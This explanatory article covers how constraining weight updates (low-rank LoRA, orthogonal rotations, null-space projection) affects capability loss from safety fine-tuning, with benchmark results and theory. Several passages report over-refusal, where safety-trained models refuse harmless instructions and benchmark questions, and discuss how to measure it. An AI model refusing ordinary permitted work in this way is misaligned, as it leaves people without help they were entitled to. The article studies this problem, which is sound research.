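# Constraining the shape of weight updates to limit capability loss from safety fine-tuning

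## Safety fine-tuning and the shape of a weight update

Safety fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language or image model so that it refuses or avoids harmful outputs. A developer trains the model on a comparatively small collection of dangerous requests and acceptable responses. The model usually becomes safer, but it often also becomes worse at mathematics, factual recall or following instructions, even though none of the training examples teach it to.

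All of these changes in behaviour come from changes in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Full fine-tuning can change every weight freely. Several research groups have asked whether the unwanted losses shrink when the developer restricts the form of the weight change by limiting its number of independent directions, allowing only rotations, or keeping it out of directions that other abilities use.

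### Safety training and the alignment tax

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, list three common kinds of safety training for language models. Refusal-oriented supervised fine-tuning (refusal SFT) pairs harmful requests with safe answers, typically refusals, and raises the probability of those answers word by word. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two answers to the same request, one harmless and one harmful, and makes the harmless one more probable relative to the other, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward signal scores them for safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, chose refusal SFT partly because it needs no separate reward model.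 Developers also use these methods in sequence. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, tested SFT, DPO, and SFT followed by DPO, using a safety dataset of 10,000 examples.

The alignment tax is the drop in general ability that comes with alignment training; where the training is for safety, many authors call it the safety tax. Sun and colleagues define it as a difference of scores:

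tax = (benchmark score before training) − (benchmark score after training)

A model that scores 70 before alignment training and 66 after it has an alignment tax of four points. The tax can also be negative, when training raises the score. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, calls this the performance tax, to distinguish it from the money and effort spent on alignment and from the delay before a product can ship. Leike also suggests measuring it by the extra computation the aligned model needs to regain its old score. If the model must write two answers and keep the better one to do so, the tax is 100%. Research on weight updates mostly uses the difference in scores. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, objects that this difference is only a measurement, and proposes a geometric definition based on the angle between safety and capability directions inside the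 model.

A model trained so lightly that it hardly becomes safer will also lose hardly any capability. A fair test of two methods therefore compares their capability at checkpoints (saved stages of training) that are equally safe, which is called a matched-safety comparison. When Mou and colleagues fully fine-tuned models on safety data alone, two of the models lost most of their score on a broad knowledge test, and manual inspection showed that the safety-trained models often refused benign instructions. Some of that loss may come from this over-refusal rather than from missing knowledge.

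Mou and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, treat the tax as a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities while it trains on something new. Sun and colleagues add that the choice of data, a badly specified objective, the calibration of refusals and the optimizer's settings can also lower scores. A constraint on the shape of the update acts directly only on the forgetting.

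### Describing a change in weights

Most of the computation in a language model consists of matrix multiplications. A weight matrix W takes a list of numbers x, the input vector, and returns the output vector Wx. Each row of W is one neuron, and its product with x gives one entry of the output. If W₀ is the matrix before fine-tuning and W the matrix after, the weight update is

ΔW = W − W₀

For an input x, the layer's output changes by ΔW·x. A large update can therefore leave an ability unharmed if ΔW·x is zero for the inputs that ability depends on.

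Singular value decomposition factors any matrix W as USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are the matching perpendicular output directions, and the diagonal entries of S, called the singular values, are the amounts by which W scales each input direction. The rank of W is the number of nonzero singular values, which is the number of independent directions in which W acts. The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of W. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

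Rank counts every direction with a nonzero singular value equally, however small that value is. Stable rank gives less weight to directions with small singular values. It is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value, so a matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 1 has rank 3 but a stable rank of only 1.02. Xue and Mirzasoleiman computed the stable rank of the updates that full safety fine-tuning had made to a reasoning model with 14 billion weights, and found values of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Earlier work had suggested that only a few directions govern refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman conjectured that the remaining changes were unnecessary and had damaged the model's reasoning.

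### Low-rank, rotated and projected updates

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, began as a way to save memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original matrix and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose scaled product they add to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The update BA therefore cannot have a rank above r. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins with the original model. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀, and the model runs as fast as before.

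The factor α is a constant that the developer picks. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it as controlling the magnitude of the update, separately from r. Hu and colleagues observe that, with the Adam optimizer and a suitable starting point, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate. The rank r caps the number of directions in the update, but it does not select those directions or limit how far the weights move along them. When Mou and colleagues compared Frobenius norms, their LoRA safety updates were larger than the full fine-tuning updates in most layers, even though the LoRA models kept more of their general ability.

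Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) instead keeps W₀ frozen and trains an orthogonal matrix Q, so that QW₀ replaces W₀. An orthogonal matrix satisfies QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix, and multiplying vectors by Q rotates or reflects them without changing their lengths or the angles between them. The singular values of W₀ also stay the same, as *HOFT* (2025) points out. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning*, developed the method for image generators on the hypothesis that the angles between neurons hold much of what a network has learned. They summarise those angles by the hyperspherical energy, which is the sum of the inverse distances between all pairs of neurons after each neuron is scaled to length one. The energy is lower when the neurons are spread more evenly over the sphere, and rotating all of them together leaves it unchanged.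 Butterfly fine-tuning (BOFT) is a variant that builds Q as a product of sparse matrices, which contain mostly zeros.

Whether Q preserves the angles between neurons depends on which side of W₀ it multiplies. Qiu and colleagues write neurons as columns and compute (QW₀)ᵀx. With neurons as rows, the same operation is W₀Qᵀx, which rotates the input before the old weights act on it and so preserves the angles between neurons. With the same row convention, QW₀x rotates the output instead, which preserves the length of every output but can change the angles between neurons. On either side, ΔW can have full rank, so a rotation is generally not a low-rank update.

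A projected update starts from an update of any shape and loses the part that lies along directions important to other abilities. Let the columns of U now be perpendicular unit vectors that span those protected directions. The part of a vector g inside them is U(Uᵀg), and subtracting it leaves

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

Sun and colleagues apply this formula at each training step. Their g is the gradient of the safety loss, a vector with one entry for every trained weight. The protected directions come from gradients on small sets of general data, such as helpfulness and truthfulness data, and the method recomputes them every few steps because they shift as the weights change. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) projects the gradients of reinforcement learning for safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*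 (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses the same algebra after training to keep or delete the part of a ΔW that lies in a chosen subspace, which is the set of all combinations of some directions.

### What "orthogonal" refers to

Work on all three constraints uses the word "orthogonal", with three different meanings. In orthogonal fine-tuning, it describes the matrix Q that multiplies the weights. Q stays exactly orthogonal throughout training, but this preserves only lengths and angles, so an update may still change the weights along the directions an ability depends on.

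In work on projection, by contrast, the update itself is orthogonal to capability directions. Young uses this sense to define a tax rate that is 0 if the safety direction is perpendicular to every capability direction and 1 if it lies entirely within their span. Orthogonality protects less than it may seem to. Sun and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only to first order, for steps small enough that the curvature of the loss does not matter, and only for the reference data they chose. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) study the reverse problem, in which ordinary fine-tuning erodes safety. They prove that, under certain conditions on curvature, an update that starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions will bend into them as training continues.

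Mou and colleagues use the word for a property they measured after training but did not impose. They computed the cosines between the eight strongest input directions of ΔW and the eight strongest of W₀. The largest cosine was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The contrast is clear, but the low figure is hard to judge without a baseline, since random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Ponkshe and colleagues give a baseline for their own overlap score, which runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. Two random sets of eight directions in 4,096 dimensions score about 0.002 on average. Weight matrices in these models typically have full rank, so they act on every input direction and no update can be perpendicular to all of them. Mou and colleagues' result covers only the strongest eight,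 and an ability may well depend on weaker ones.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose a layer has weight matrix W = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first coordinate of its input and leaves the second unchanged. Let k = (1, 0) be an input on which some capability depends, and s = (0, 1) an input that signals a harmful request. Before fine-tuning, the layer outputs (2, 0) for k and (0, 1) for s.

Suppose safety training should strengthen the response to s by adding u = (0, 1) to the output. The rank-one update usᵀ does this. For any input x, it adds u times the dot product of s and x, so the output for k does not change, because s and k are perpendicular. The update ukᵀ has the same rank and norm, but it changes the output for k and not for s. The table compares these two updates with a 10-degree rotation applied to the output (QW) or to the input (WQᵀ).

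| Update | Rank of ΔW | Frobenius norm of ΔW | Output for k | Output for s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| usᵀ | 1 | 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| ukᵀ | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| rotation of the output, QW | 2 | 0.39 | (1.97, 0.35) | (−0.17, 0.98) |
| rotation of the input, WQᵀ | 2 | 0.39 | (1.97, −0.17) | (0.35, 0.98) |

Rotating the output keeps the length of the output for k at 2 but changes its direction, so a later layer that reads the second coordinate now receives 0.35 instead of 0. The capability would survive if the next layer undid the rotation, but the constraint does not ensure this. The angle between the two neurons also falls from 90 to about 76 degrees. Rotating the input, as Qiu and colleagues do, keeps the neurons perpendicular, with lengths 2 and 1, but the output for k shrinks slightly to a length of 1.98 and turns the other way. Both rotations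 are less than half the size of usᵀ, but they change the output for k, which usᵀ leaves unchanged.

Projection directly constrains which input directions an update acts on, which a limit on rank does not. An unconstrained update u(k + s)ᵀ would change the outputs for both k and s. Removing its part along k leaves usᵀ, which also has rank one but does not change the output for k.

This result holds only when k and s are exactly perpendicular. If the capability input tilts 10 degrees towards s, to (0.98, 0.17), usᵀ shifts its output by 0.17u. If LoRA had produced that update, doubling α with B and A held fixed would double the shift but leave the rank at one.

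## Capability losses measured after safety training of language models

In the two-by-two example, k is defined as the input that the capability depends on. Nobody knows the corresponding inputs for a real model, so researchers measure capability loss with benchmark scores.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported capability losses in InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people, then used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to reward answers that human labellers were likely to prefer. The training aimed to make the model helpful and honest as well as harmless, so the losses reflect alignment training in general. For the largest model, with 175 billion weights, the score on the reading test SQuADv2 fell from 69.8 to 52.0,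 and the French-to-English translation score fell from 39.9 to 26.6. When the PPO stage also included further training on GPT-3's original kind of text, the scores were 69.9 and 36.8.

The size of the loss also depended on the prompt. On DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, the model with the mixed-in text scored 12.3 points below GPT-3 when the prompt contained no solved examples, but 1.9 points below when it contained a few. The weights were the same both times, so training had probably not destroyed most of the ability that seemed to be missing without examples.

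### The Safety Tax experiments

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, isolated the effect of safety training on large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their main model was s1.1-32B, which another group had trained from Qwen-32B-instruct on worked solutions. That reasoning training had raised the model's average score on three benchmarks from 40.76 to 63.40, but also raised the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully from 16.7% to 60.4%.

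To restore safety, Huang and colleagues fully fine-tuned the model for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They compared two datasets, DirectRefusal, which they built, and SafeChain, which came from another group. In DirectRefusal, the chain of thought is always "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the chain of thought is long and addresses the particular request before the refusal. They tested safety by putting 1,000 new harmful questions to each model and having a moderation model judge the answers. They tested reasoning on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (PhD-level multiple-choice science questions) and MATH-500 (mathematics problems).

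| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the average reasoning score fell by 30.91 points. The model became worse at reasoning than Qwen-32B-instruct, so it had lost more than reasoning training had added. Training on SafeChain lowered the average by 7.09 points, part of which comes from AIME, where a 10-point drop is only three problems. The SafeChain model also gave harmful answers almost twice as often as Qwen-32B-instruct. Because the two trained models were not equally safe, the comparison does not show which data would reduce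 reasoning less at the same level of safety.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test with two other reasoning models built on Qwen-32B-instruct, measuring reasoning only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 55.56 to 40.40 and that of LIMO-32B from 49.49 to 34.85, while their rates of harmful answers fell to 6.3% and 1.2%. With SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost only one point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain data, but it gave harmful answers to 42.1% of the harmful questions. LIMO-32B lost eight points with SafeChain and became no safer, as its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

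Huang and colleagues conclude from these results that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three models with a common ancestor, two datasets and one training recipe, and they leave open whether it extends to reinforcement learning. *SafeChain* had reported that training on its dataset could raise some reasoning scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss must occur.

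Huang and colleagues imitated DeepSeek-R1's training process in simplified form, but DeepSeek-R1 itself showed no broad capability loss. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for each stage of training. The last stage used reinforcement learning with rewards for correct reasoning, and added rewards for helpfulness and safety in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. Over that stage, the AIME score rose from 78.1 to 79.8 and the MATH-500 score from 95.4 to 97.3. The largest drop was on C-SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in Chinese, from 66.9 to 63.7. Since the model was still training on reasoning problems, gains from those may have masked losses from the safety rewards.

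Huang and colleagues did not test for over-refusal or report how long their models reasoned on the benchmarks. DirectRefusal trains a model to reason in one sentence. If the model also reasoned that briefly on competition mathematics, its score would drop even if its mathematical ability were intact. One of their examples does look like lost ability. When they asked for a Spanish swear word beginning with f, s1.1-32B found one, while the SafeChain version tried to answer but could not find it.

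### Lost ability and unanswered questions

A score can fall because a model answers fewer questions or because it answers them less accurately:

benchmark score = (share of questions with a usable answer) × (accuracy on those questions)

A model can give fewer usable answers without any change in its weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional classifiers that detect requests in risky fields such as cybersecurity and biology. When the classifiers trigger, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers do not trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, a weight update cannot explain the gap between them. To account for this, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores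 for Fable 5, one that included the answers from Opus 4.8 and one that counted every refusal as a failure, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports.

Safety fine-tuning can produce a similar gap by changing the weights. Mou and colleagues fully fine-tuned four models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) paired with safe answers, and used no general data. Afterwards, at most 0.1% of the attacks in the WildJailbreak test succeeded against any of the four. The table gives each model's scores on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), MATH-500 and HumanEval (programming tasks) before and after the fine-tuning.

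| Model | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.43 → 67.22 | 71.2 → 60.4 | 80.94 → 79.69 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.49 → 45.18 | 74.8 → 59.4 | 81.22 → 71.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.48 → 9.34 | 45.8 → 32.6 | 68.63 → 66.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.81 → 6.25 | 10.0 → 0.4 | 40.24 → 38.96 |

Llama-3.1-8B lost only two points on HumanEval but 45 on MMLU, where it scored 9.34. Forgetting alone is a poor explanation for that score, because each MMLU question has four options and a model that knew nothing but always named a letter would score about 25. Mou and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it started with the right option, so a refusal counted as wrong. The model must therefore have failed to name a letter on many questions. If its accuracy when it did name one was between 25% and its original 54%, it named a letter on only about 17% to 37% of the questions.

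The over-refusal that Mou and colleagues saw on manual inspection probably explains some of the missing answer letters, but it was not the only problem. In one example, their DPO-trained Llama-3.1-8B ignored the required format on a multiple-choice question and also got the answer wrong. Without a count of refusals, format errors and wrong letters, readers cannot tell from the MMLU score how much knowledge survived.

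Two other results for Llama-3.1-8B also suggest that much of it did. Full DPO on the safety data lowered MMLU to 11.83 but left MATH-500 unchanged at 45.8. When Mou and colleagues added 12,000 general examples to refusal SFT, MMLU rose to 63.41, nine points above the original model's 54.48. Those examples are unlikely to have taught the model so much about MMLU's 57 subjects. They may have taught it to answer in the expected form, in which case even the original score understated its knowledge.

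The Qwen models' losses are harder to attribute to refusal. Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 points on MATH-500 but kept most of its MMLU score, so it was not refusing harmless questions in large numbers. It had either become worse at mathematics or stopped working through problems as carefully.

A single average would hide these differences. Full DPO lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average across the three benchmarks in the table by 14.6 points, but nearly all of that drop came from MMLU. Averages can also mislead researchers who compare training methods, because a constrained update that only prevented refusals and format errors could gain more than 40 points on this version of MMLU and appear to have protected the model's knowledge. This caution applies to Mou and colleagues' LoRA models, which kept nearly all of their MMLU scores.

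### Tests for over-refusal

Over-refusal benchmarks test models on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a computer process. The widely used XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The unsafe prompts are necessary because a model that answered everything would have a perfect over-refusal score. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on fixed refusals refused 9.2% of the harmless prompts and 76.0% of the unsafe ones. A language model classified each response as a whole, because a search for typical refusal phrases can miss a refusal phrased as a polite explanation.

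Some tests use finer categories than answered or refused. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used the OR-Bench classifier, which separates direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. The 580-prompt benchmark in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has a category for partial refusals, which a yes-or-no classifier could count as answers.

A low refusal rate on ordinary benchmarks does not guarantee a low rate on XSTest. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined defences that developers add to a model to block jailbreaks. With two of these defences, the model refused fewer than 1% of questions on average across science, mathematics and programming benchmarks, but its refusal rate on XSTest rose by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points. A high refusal rate on XSTest also does not show that refusals caused a drop in MMLU accuracy. To show that, researchers need to count refusals and unusable answers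 on MMLU itself and report accuracy on the remaining questions. Even this accuracy can mislead if the model mostly refuses questions it would have got wrong.

Strong safety training does not have to cause heavy over-refusal. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to most harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

### From a measured loss to its cause

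A model that gives a wrong answer in the correct format may still have the relevant knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that scores often fall because the model loses "task alignment", its ability to apply what it knows to a task, rather than the knowledge itself.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, studied forgetting using biographies of invented people. They trained a model on two sets of biographies, then fine-tuned it on new ones that overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered although the model never saw those facts again, and then slowly declined. The early collapse came from a shift that moved the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, which hid the facts without erasing them. A benchmark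 run at the lowest point would have recorded a large loss without showing that the facts were still stored. The experiment tested factual recall and involved no safety training, so it shows only that such hidden losses can occur.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) attributes the safety tax, a reasoning model's loss of capability, directly to safety training. This is reasonable when only the safety training separates the two checkpoints, as in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. But comparing the model before and after training does not identify what in the training caused the loss. The safety update may have interfered with weight directions that reasoning depends on, the model may have learned to think briefly, or the training steps may have been too large. Huang and colleagues did not analyse the weights, and their learning rate was 50 times the one Mou and colleagues used for full fine-tuning.

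Mou and colleagues measured how much training changed the weights and found that larger updates did not consistently cause larger capability losses. DPO changed the weights much less than refusal SFT did, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by almost as much. Adding general data to the training made the update larger but raised the MMLU score. The direction of an update may matter more than its size, but the same results would appear if the general data had only taught the model to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter.

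An experiment that alters the weight update can distinguish between these explanations, unlike benchmark scores. Palit and colleagues removed only one direction from each weight update in a pretrained language model, and the model recalled the old facts again.

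## Theory of low-rank and projected updates

Palit and colleagues removed a harmful direction after seeing its effect. A developer who instead restricts an update in advance needs a reason to expect it to preserve the model's other abilities. Xue and Mirzasoleiman derive such a reason for low-rank updates from a model with a single weight matrix, which is simple enough to solve exactly. For projected updates, the reason comes from calculating how a training step changes the outputs or losses that the developer wants to preserve.

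### A regression model with two tasks

The base task stands for the capability to preserve, such as reasoning, and the safety task stands for what safety fine-tuning teaches. As before, the output for an input x is Wx, although Xue and Mirzasoleiman write the product in the opposite order.

Both tasks have the same form. Each input is the sum of a signal z, which lies in a subspace belonging to the task, and noise ξ, which is perpendicular to that subspace. Signal and noise are independent Gaussian vectors with mean zero, and their standard deviations in each direction are a and σ. The correct output is Tz, where T is the task's target map. The error is therefore

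Wx − Tz = (W − T)z + Wξ

The loss is the average squared length of this error. The cross term averages to zero because signal and noise are independent, which leaves

loss(W) = a²‖(W − T)P‖² + σ²‖W(I − P)‖²

Here P projects onto the signal subspace and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The a² term measures error in the response to the signal, the σ² term measures any response to the noise, and only W = T makes both zero.

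From here on, the subscript 0 marks the base task and 1 the safety task. Xue and Mirzasoleiman scale the tasks so that a²‖T‖² equals the same constant C in both. C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, so a base loss of C means that the whole ability has gone. Fine-tuning starts from W₀ = T₀, which is perfect for the base task, and the analysis makes three assumptions:

- **A1:** The signal subspaces of the two tasks are perpendicular.
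- **A2:** Each task has some noise, but far less than the other task's signal (σ₁ is much smaller than a₀, and σ₀ much smaller than a₁).
- **A3:** The largest singular value of T₀, divided by the smallest nonzero singular value of T₁, is less than a₁/σ₁. Only Theorem 6.3 needs this.

Full fine-tuning runs gradient descent on the safety loss until it converges. The only minimum of that loss is T₁, so nothing of T₀ remains. By Theorem 6.1, the resulting safety loss is zero and the base loss is at least C.

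Noise in the safety task causes this forgetting. Because of A1, the directions that carry the base signal contain only noise in the safety task. T₀ responds to these directions, but the correct safety output does not depend on them, so gradient descent shrinks the response to zero. Keeping T₀ intact would add only C(σ₁/a₀)² to the safety loss, or 0.0001C if the noise is a hundredth of the base signal.

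### What a limit on rank protects

LoRA adds an update of rank at most r to W₀. Xue and Mirzasoleiman again study the converged solution, which is the update of this form with the lowest safety loss.

Theorem 6.2 says when r is too small. An update of rank r can reproduce at most r of the safety map's singular directions. Each of them contributes at most the square of the largest singular value to ‖T₁‖², so

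safety loss ≥ C(1 − r/D₁)

where D₁ is the stable rank of T₁, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman call its intrinsic dimension. If D₁ were 40, the low end of the stable ranks they measured in most layers after full safety fine-tuning, LoRA with r = 8 would leave at least 80% of the safety loss. Their own experiments, in which rank one was enough, suggest that safety itself needs far fewer directions.

Theorem 6.3 covers the opposite case, in which r is at least the rank of T₁. The safety loss is then close to zero, and

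base loss ≤ C·(overshoot)/D₀ + a small term

The overshoot is r minus the rank of T₁, and D₀ is the intrinsic dimension of T₀. According to the proof, LoRA first uses its rank to fit T₁, because under A3 fitting any safety direction lowers the safety loss more than any other change would. Any remaining rank can lower the safety loss only by suppressing the response to noise, which means deleting parts of T₀. LoRA deletes the largest singular directions of T₀ first because they respond most strongly. Deleting one direction removes only a small share of the base task if the task is spread over many directions, but nearly all of it if the task is concentrated in one.

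Xue and Mirzasoleiman illustrate this with simulated base tasks of intrinsic dimension 1.2, 15.5 and 118.5. At 1.2, no choice of r gave a low loss on both tasks. At 15.5, only a narrow range of r did, and at 118.5 the range was wide. Suppose rank 1 suffices for safety but the developer chooses r = 8, an overshoot of 7. The theorem then limits the base loss to 7C/118.5, or about 0.06C, at dimension 118.5 and to about 0.45C at 15.5. At 1.2 the bound is 5.8C, which is uninformative because the base loss is only about C even when the whole ability is lost.

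The proof of Theorem 6.3 has a gap, however. It splits the update into a part that acts on safety inputs and a part that acts on all other inputs, and assumes that the ranks of the parts add up to the rank of the whole. In the earlier two-by-two example, the update u(k + s)ᵀ has rank one, but its parts, ukᵀ and usᵀ, also have rank one each, so their ranks add up to two. A single rank of the LoRA update can therefore fit part of the safety map and erase part of the base map, as long as both write to the same output direction.

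The theorem fails when the output is a single number. Every nonzero update then has rank one, so LoRA with r = 1 can make any update that full fine-tuning can, and it erases T₀ completely. Yet the overshoot is zero, so the theorem would imply almost no loss.

Adding the assumption that the two maps write to perpendicular output directions repairs the theorem. Without that assumption, a weaker bound still holds. The standard result on best low-rank approximations gives the converged LoRA matrix as

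W = (I − QQᵀ)T₀ + QQᵀT₁

where Q has r perpendicular unit columns, each an output direction. LoRA therefore replaces the base map with the safety map in r output directions and leaves it alone in the rest. These r directions hold at most a share r/D₀ of ‖T₀‖², so the bound becomes C·r/D₀ plus a small term, with the full rank in place of the overshoot.

| Intrinsic dimension of base task | Theorem 6.3, r = 8, overshoot 7 | Weaker bound, r = 8 | Weaker bound, r = 1 |
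|---|---|---|---|
| 118.5 | 0.06C | 0.07C | 0.01C |
| 15.5 | 0.45C | 0.52C | 0.06C |
| 1.2 | 5.8C | 6.7C | 0.83C |

The correction doesn't change the main conclusion that low-rank training does little damage to capability when safety needs few directions and the base task uses many. But even training with a perfectly chosen rank loses some capability, and the loss can be large if the base task is narrow.

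It is less certain whether real capabilities meet this condition. Xue and Mirzasoleiman call reasoning "plausibly" high-rank because it is complex, but did not measure its intrinsic dimension. As support, they cite an experiment in which LoRA gave a poor trade-off on a small instruction-following model, whose abilities they consider simpler. That model also differed in size and training, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of dimension.

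A1 is an even stronger assumption. Harmful and harmless requests use the same words and grammar, so a layer probably represents them partly along the same directions. If both tasks use an input direction but require different outputs for it, no matrix can satisfy both, whatever the rank of the update.

### Stopping before convergence

Theorem 6.1 describes the end of training, but gradient descent changes the two maps at very different speeds. With learning rate η, Xue and Mirzasoleiman's formula for gradient descent gives the matrix after t steps as

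W = (1 − 2ησ₁²)ᵗ T₀ + [1 − (1 − 2ηa₁²)ᵗ] T₁

The signal strength a₁ sets how fast the model learns the safety map, and the noise strength σ₁ sets how fast it loses the base map. With a₀ = a₁ = 1, σ₁ = 0.01 and η = 0.25, each step halves the remaining error in the safety map but shrinks the base map by only 0.005%.

| Steps | Safety map learned | Base map left | Base loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.95% | below 0.000001C |
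| 1,000 | 100% | 95.1% | 0.002C |
| 10,000 | 100% | 60.7% | 0.15C |
| 100,000 | 100% | 0.7% | 0.99C |

Stopping after ten steps would produce a safe model with almost no forgetting, even without a limit on rank. The remaining steps would lower the safety loss by only about 0.0001C. In this theoretical model, low rank therefore protects against the effects of training for far too long. The theoretical model does not predict a large loss of capability from a short run of full fine-tuning, such as the five passes over 1,000 examples that lowered the reasoning score of Huang and colleagues' main model by 31 points.

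The choice of optimizer could change this. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If the gradients were exact, a weight with a tiny but steady gradient would move about as fast as one with a large gradient, and the base map could disappear almost as quickly as the safety map formed. Random variation between training batches would restore part of the difference in speed, because it adds proportionally more to the divisor where the steady gradient is small. The theorems apply to plain gradient descent and do not establish how much forgetting Adam would cause in a short run.

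### Projecting away from stored activations

A limit on rank uses no information about the base task. Null-Space constrained Policy Optimization (NSPO), the method of Niu and colleagues, starts from examples of what the model should keep doing. They run general text through the original model and record the input vectors that reach each weight matrix, one for every token (a word or piece of a word). These vectors form the columns of a matrix K. If the update satisfies

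ΔW·K = 0

then (W₀ + ΔW)K = W₀K, and the layer's output for every stored token stays the same.

K has far more columns than rows, so Niu and colleagues work with the much smaller square matrix KKᵀ. Any update ΔW with ΔW·K = 0 also satisfies ΔW·KKᵀ = 0. The converse holds too. If ΔW·KKᵀ = 0, then ΔW·KKᵀ·ΔWᵀ = 0, and the diagonal entries of that matrix sum to ‖ΔW·K‖², so ΔW·K must be zero.

The eigenvectors of KKᵀ are perpendicular input directions. The eigenvalue of each one is the sum of the squared components of all stored vectors along it, so a small eigenvalue marks a direction that general text hardly uses. The algorithm has four steps:

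1. Sample 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and programming tasks, and collect K for each layer.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of KKᵀ and keep those with eigenvalues no greater than 0.0005, as the columns of a matrix Û.
3. During safety training, compute the gradient G of the reinforcement learning objective for each weight matrix.
4. Replace G with GÛÛᵀ, which keeps only the part of the gradient that acts on the rarely used directions.

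The projection matrix ÛÛᵀ is fixed during training. Niu and colleagues also drop the usual penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs, because it pulls the model back towards its unsafe behaviour.

The inner product of the projected gradient with the original gradient is ‖GÛ‖², which cannot be negative, so a small enough projected gradient step provably does not make safety worse. If ‖GÛ‖² is zero, the step does not change the weights.

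If the null spaces were exact and all other weights stayed frozen, the model's outputs on the stored text would not change however long training lasted. The first layer would produce the same outputs on that text as before, so the second layer would receive the same inputs, and so on through the network. But the method does not protect abilities that depend on directions missing from the 1,000 stored examples.

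Real activations rarely leave any direction completely unused, which is why Niu and colleagues need a threshold. For an update confined to the directions they keep,

‖ΔW·K‖ ≤ √0.0005·‖ΔW‖ ≈ 0.022‖ΔW‖

The outputs on stored text can therefore change, but only slightly in each layer. Later layers then receive slightly different inputs from those in K, and the theory does not bound how much these differences grow through the network.

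The right threshold depends on how much text the developer stores. KKᵀ is a sum over tokens, so adding text never lowers its eigenvalues, and fewer directions remain below a fixed cut-off. In line with this, Niu and colleagues found that increasing the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples preserved more general ability but made the models less safe. Raising the threshold had the opposite effect. Adam-NSCL, an earlier method described in *LibContinual* (2025), instead sets its cut-off relative to the smallest singular value. *LibContinual* says such projections strictly avoid interference, but this is true only of an exact null space. It also notes that they make new tasks harder to learn.

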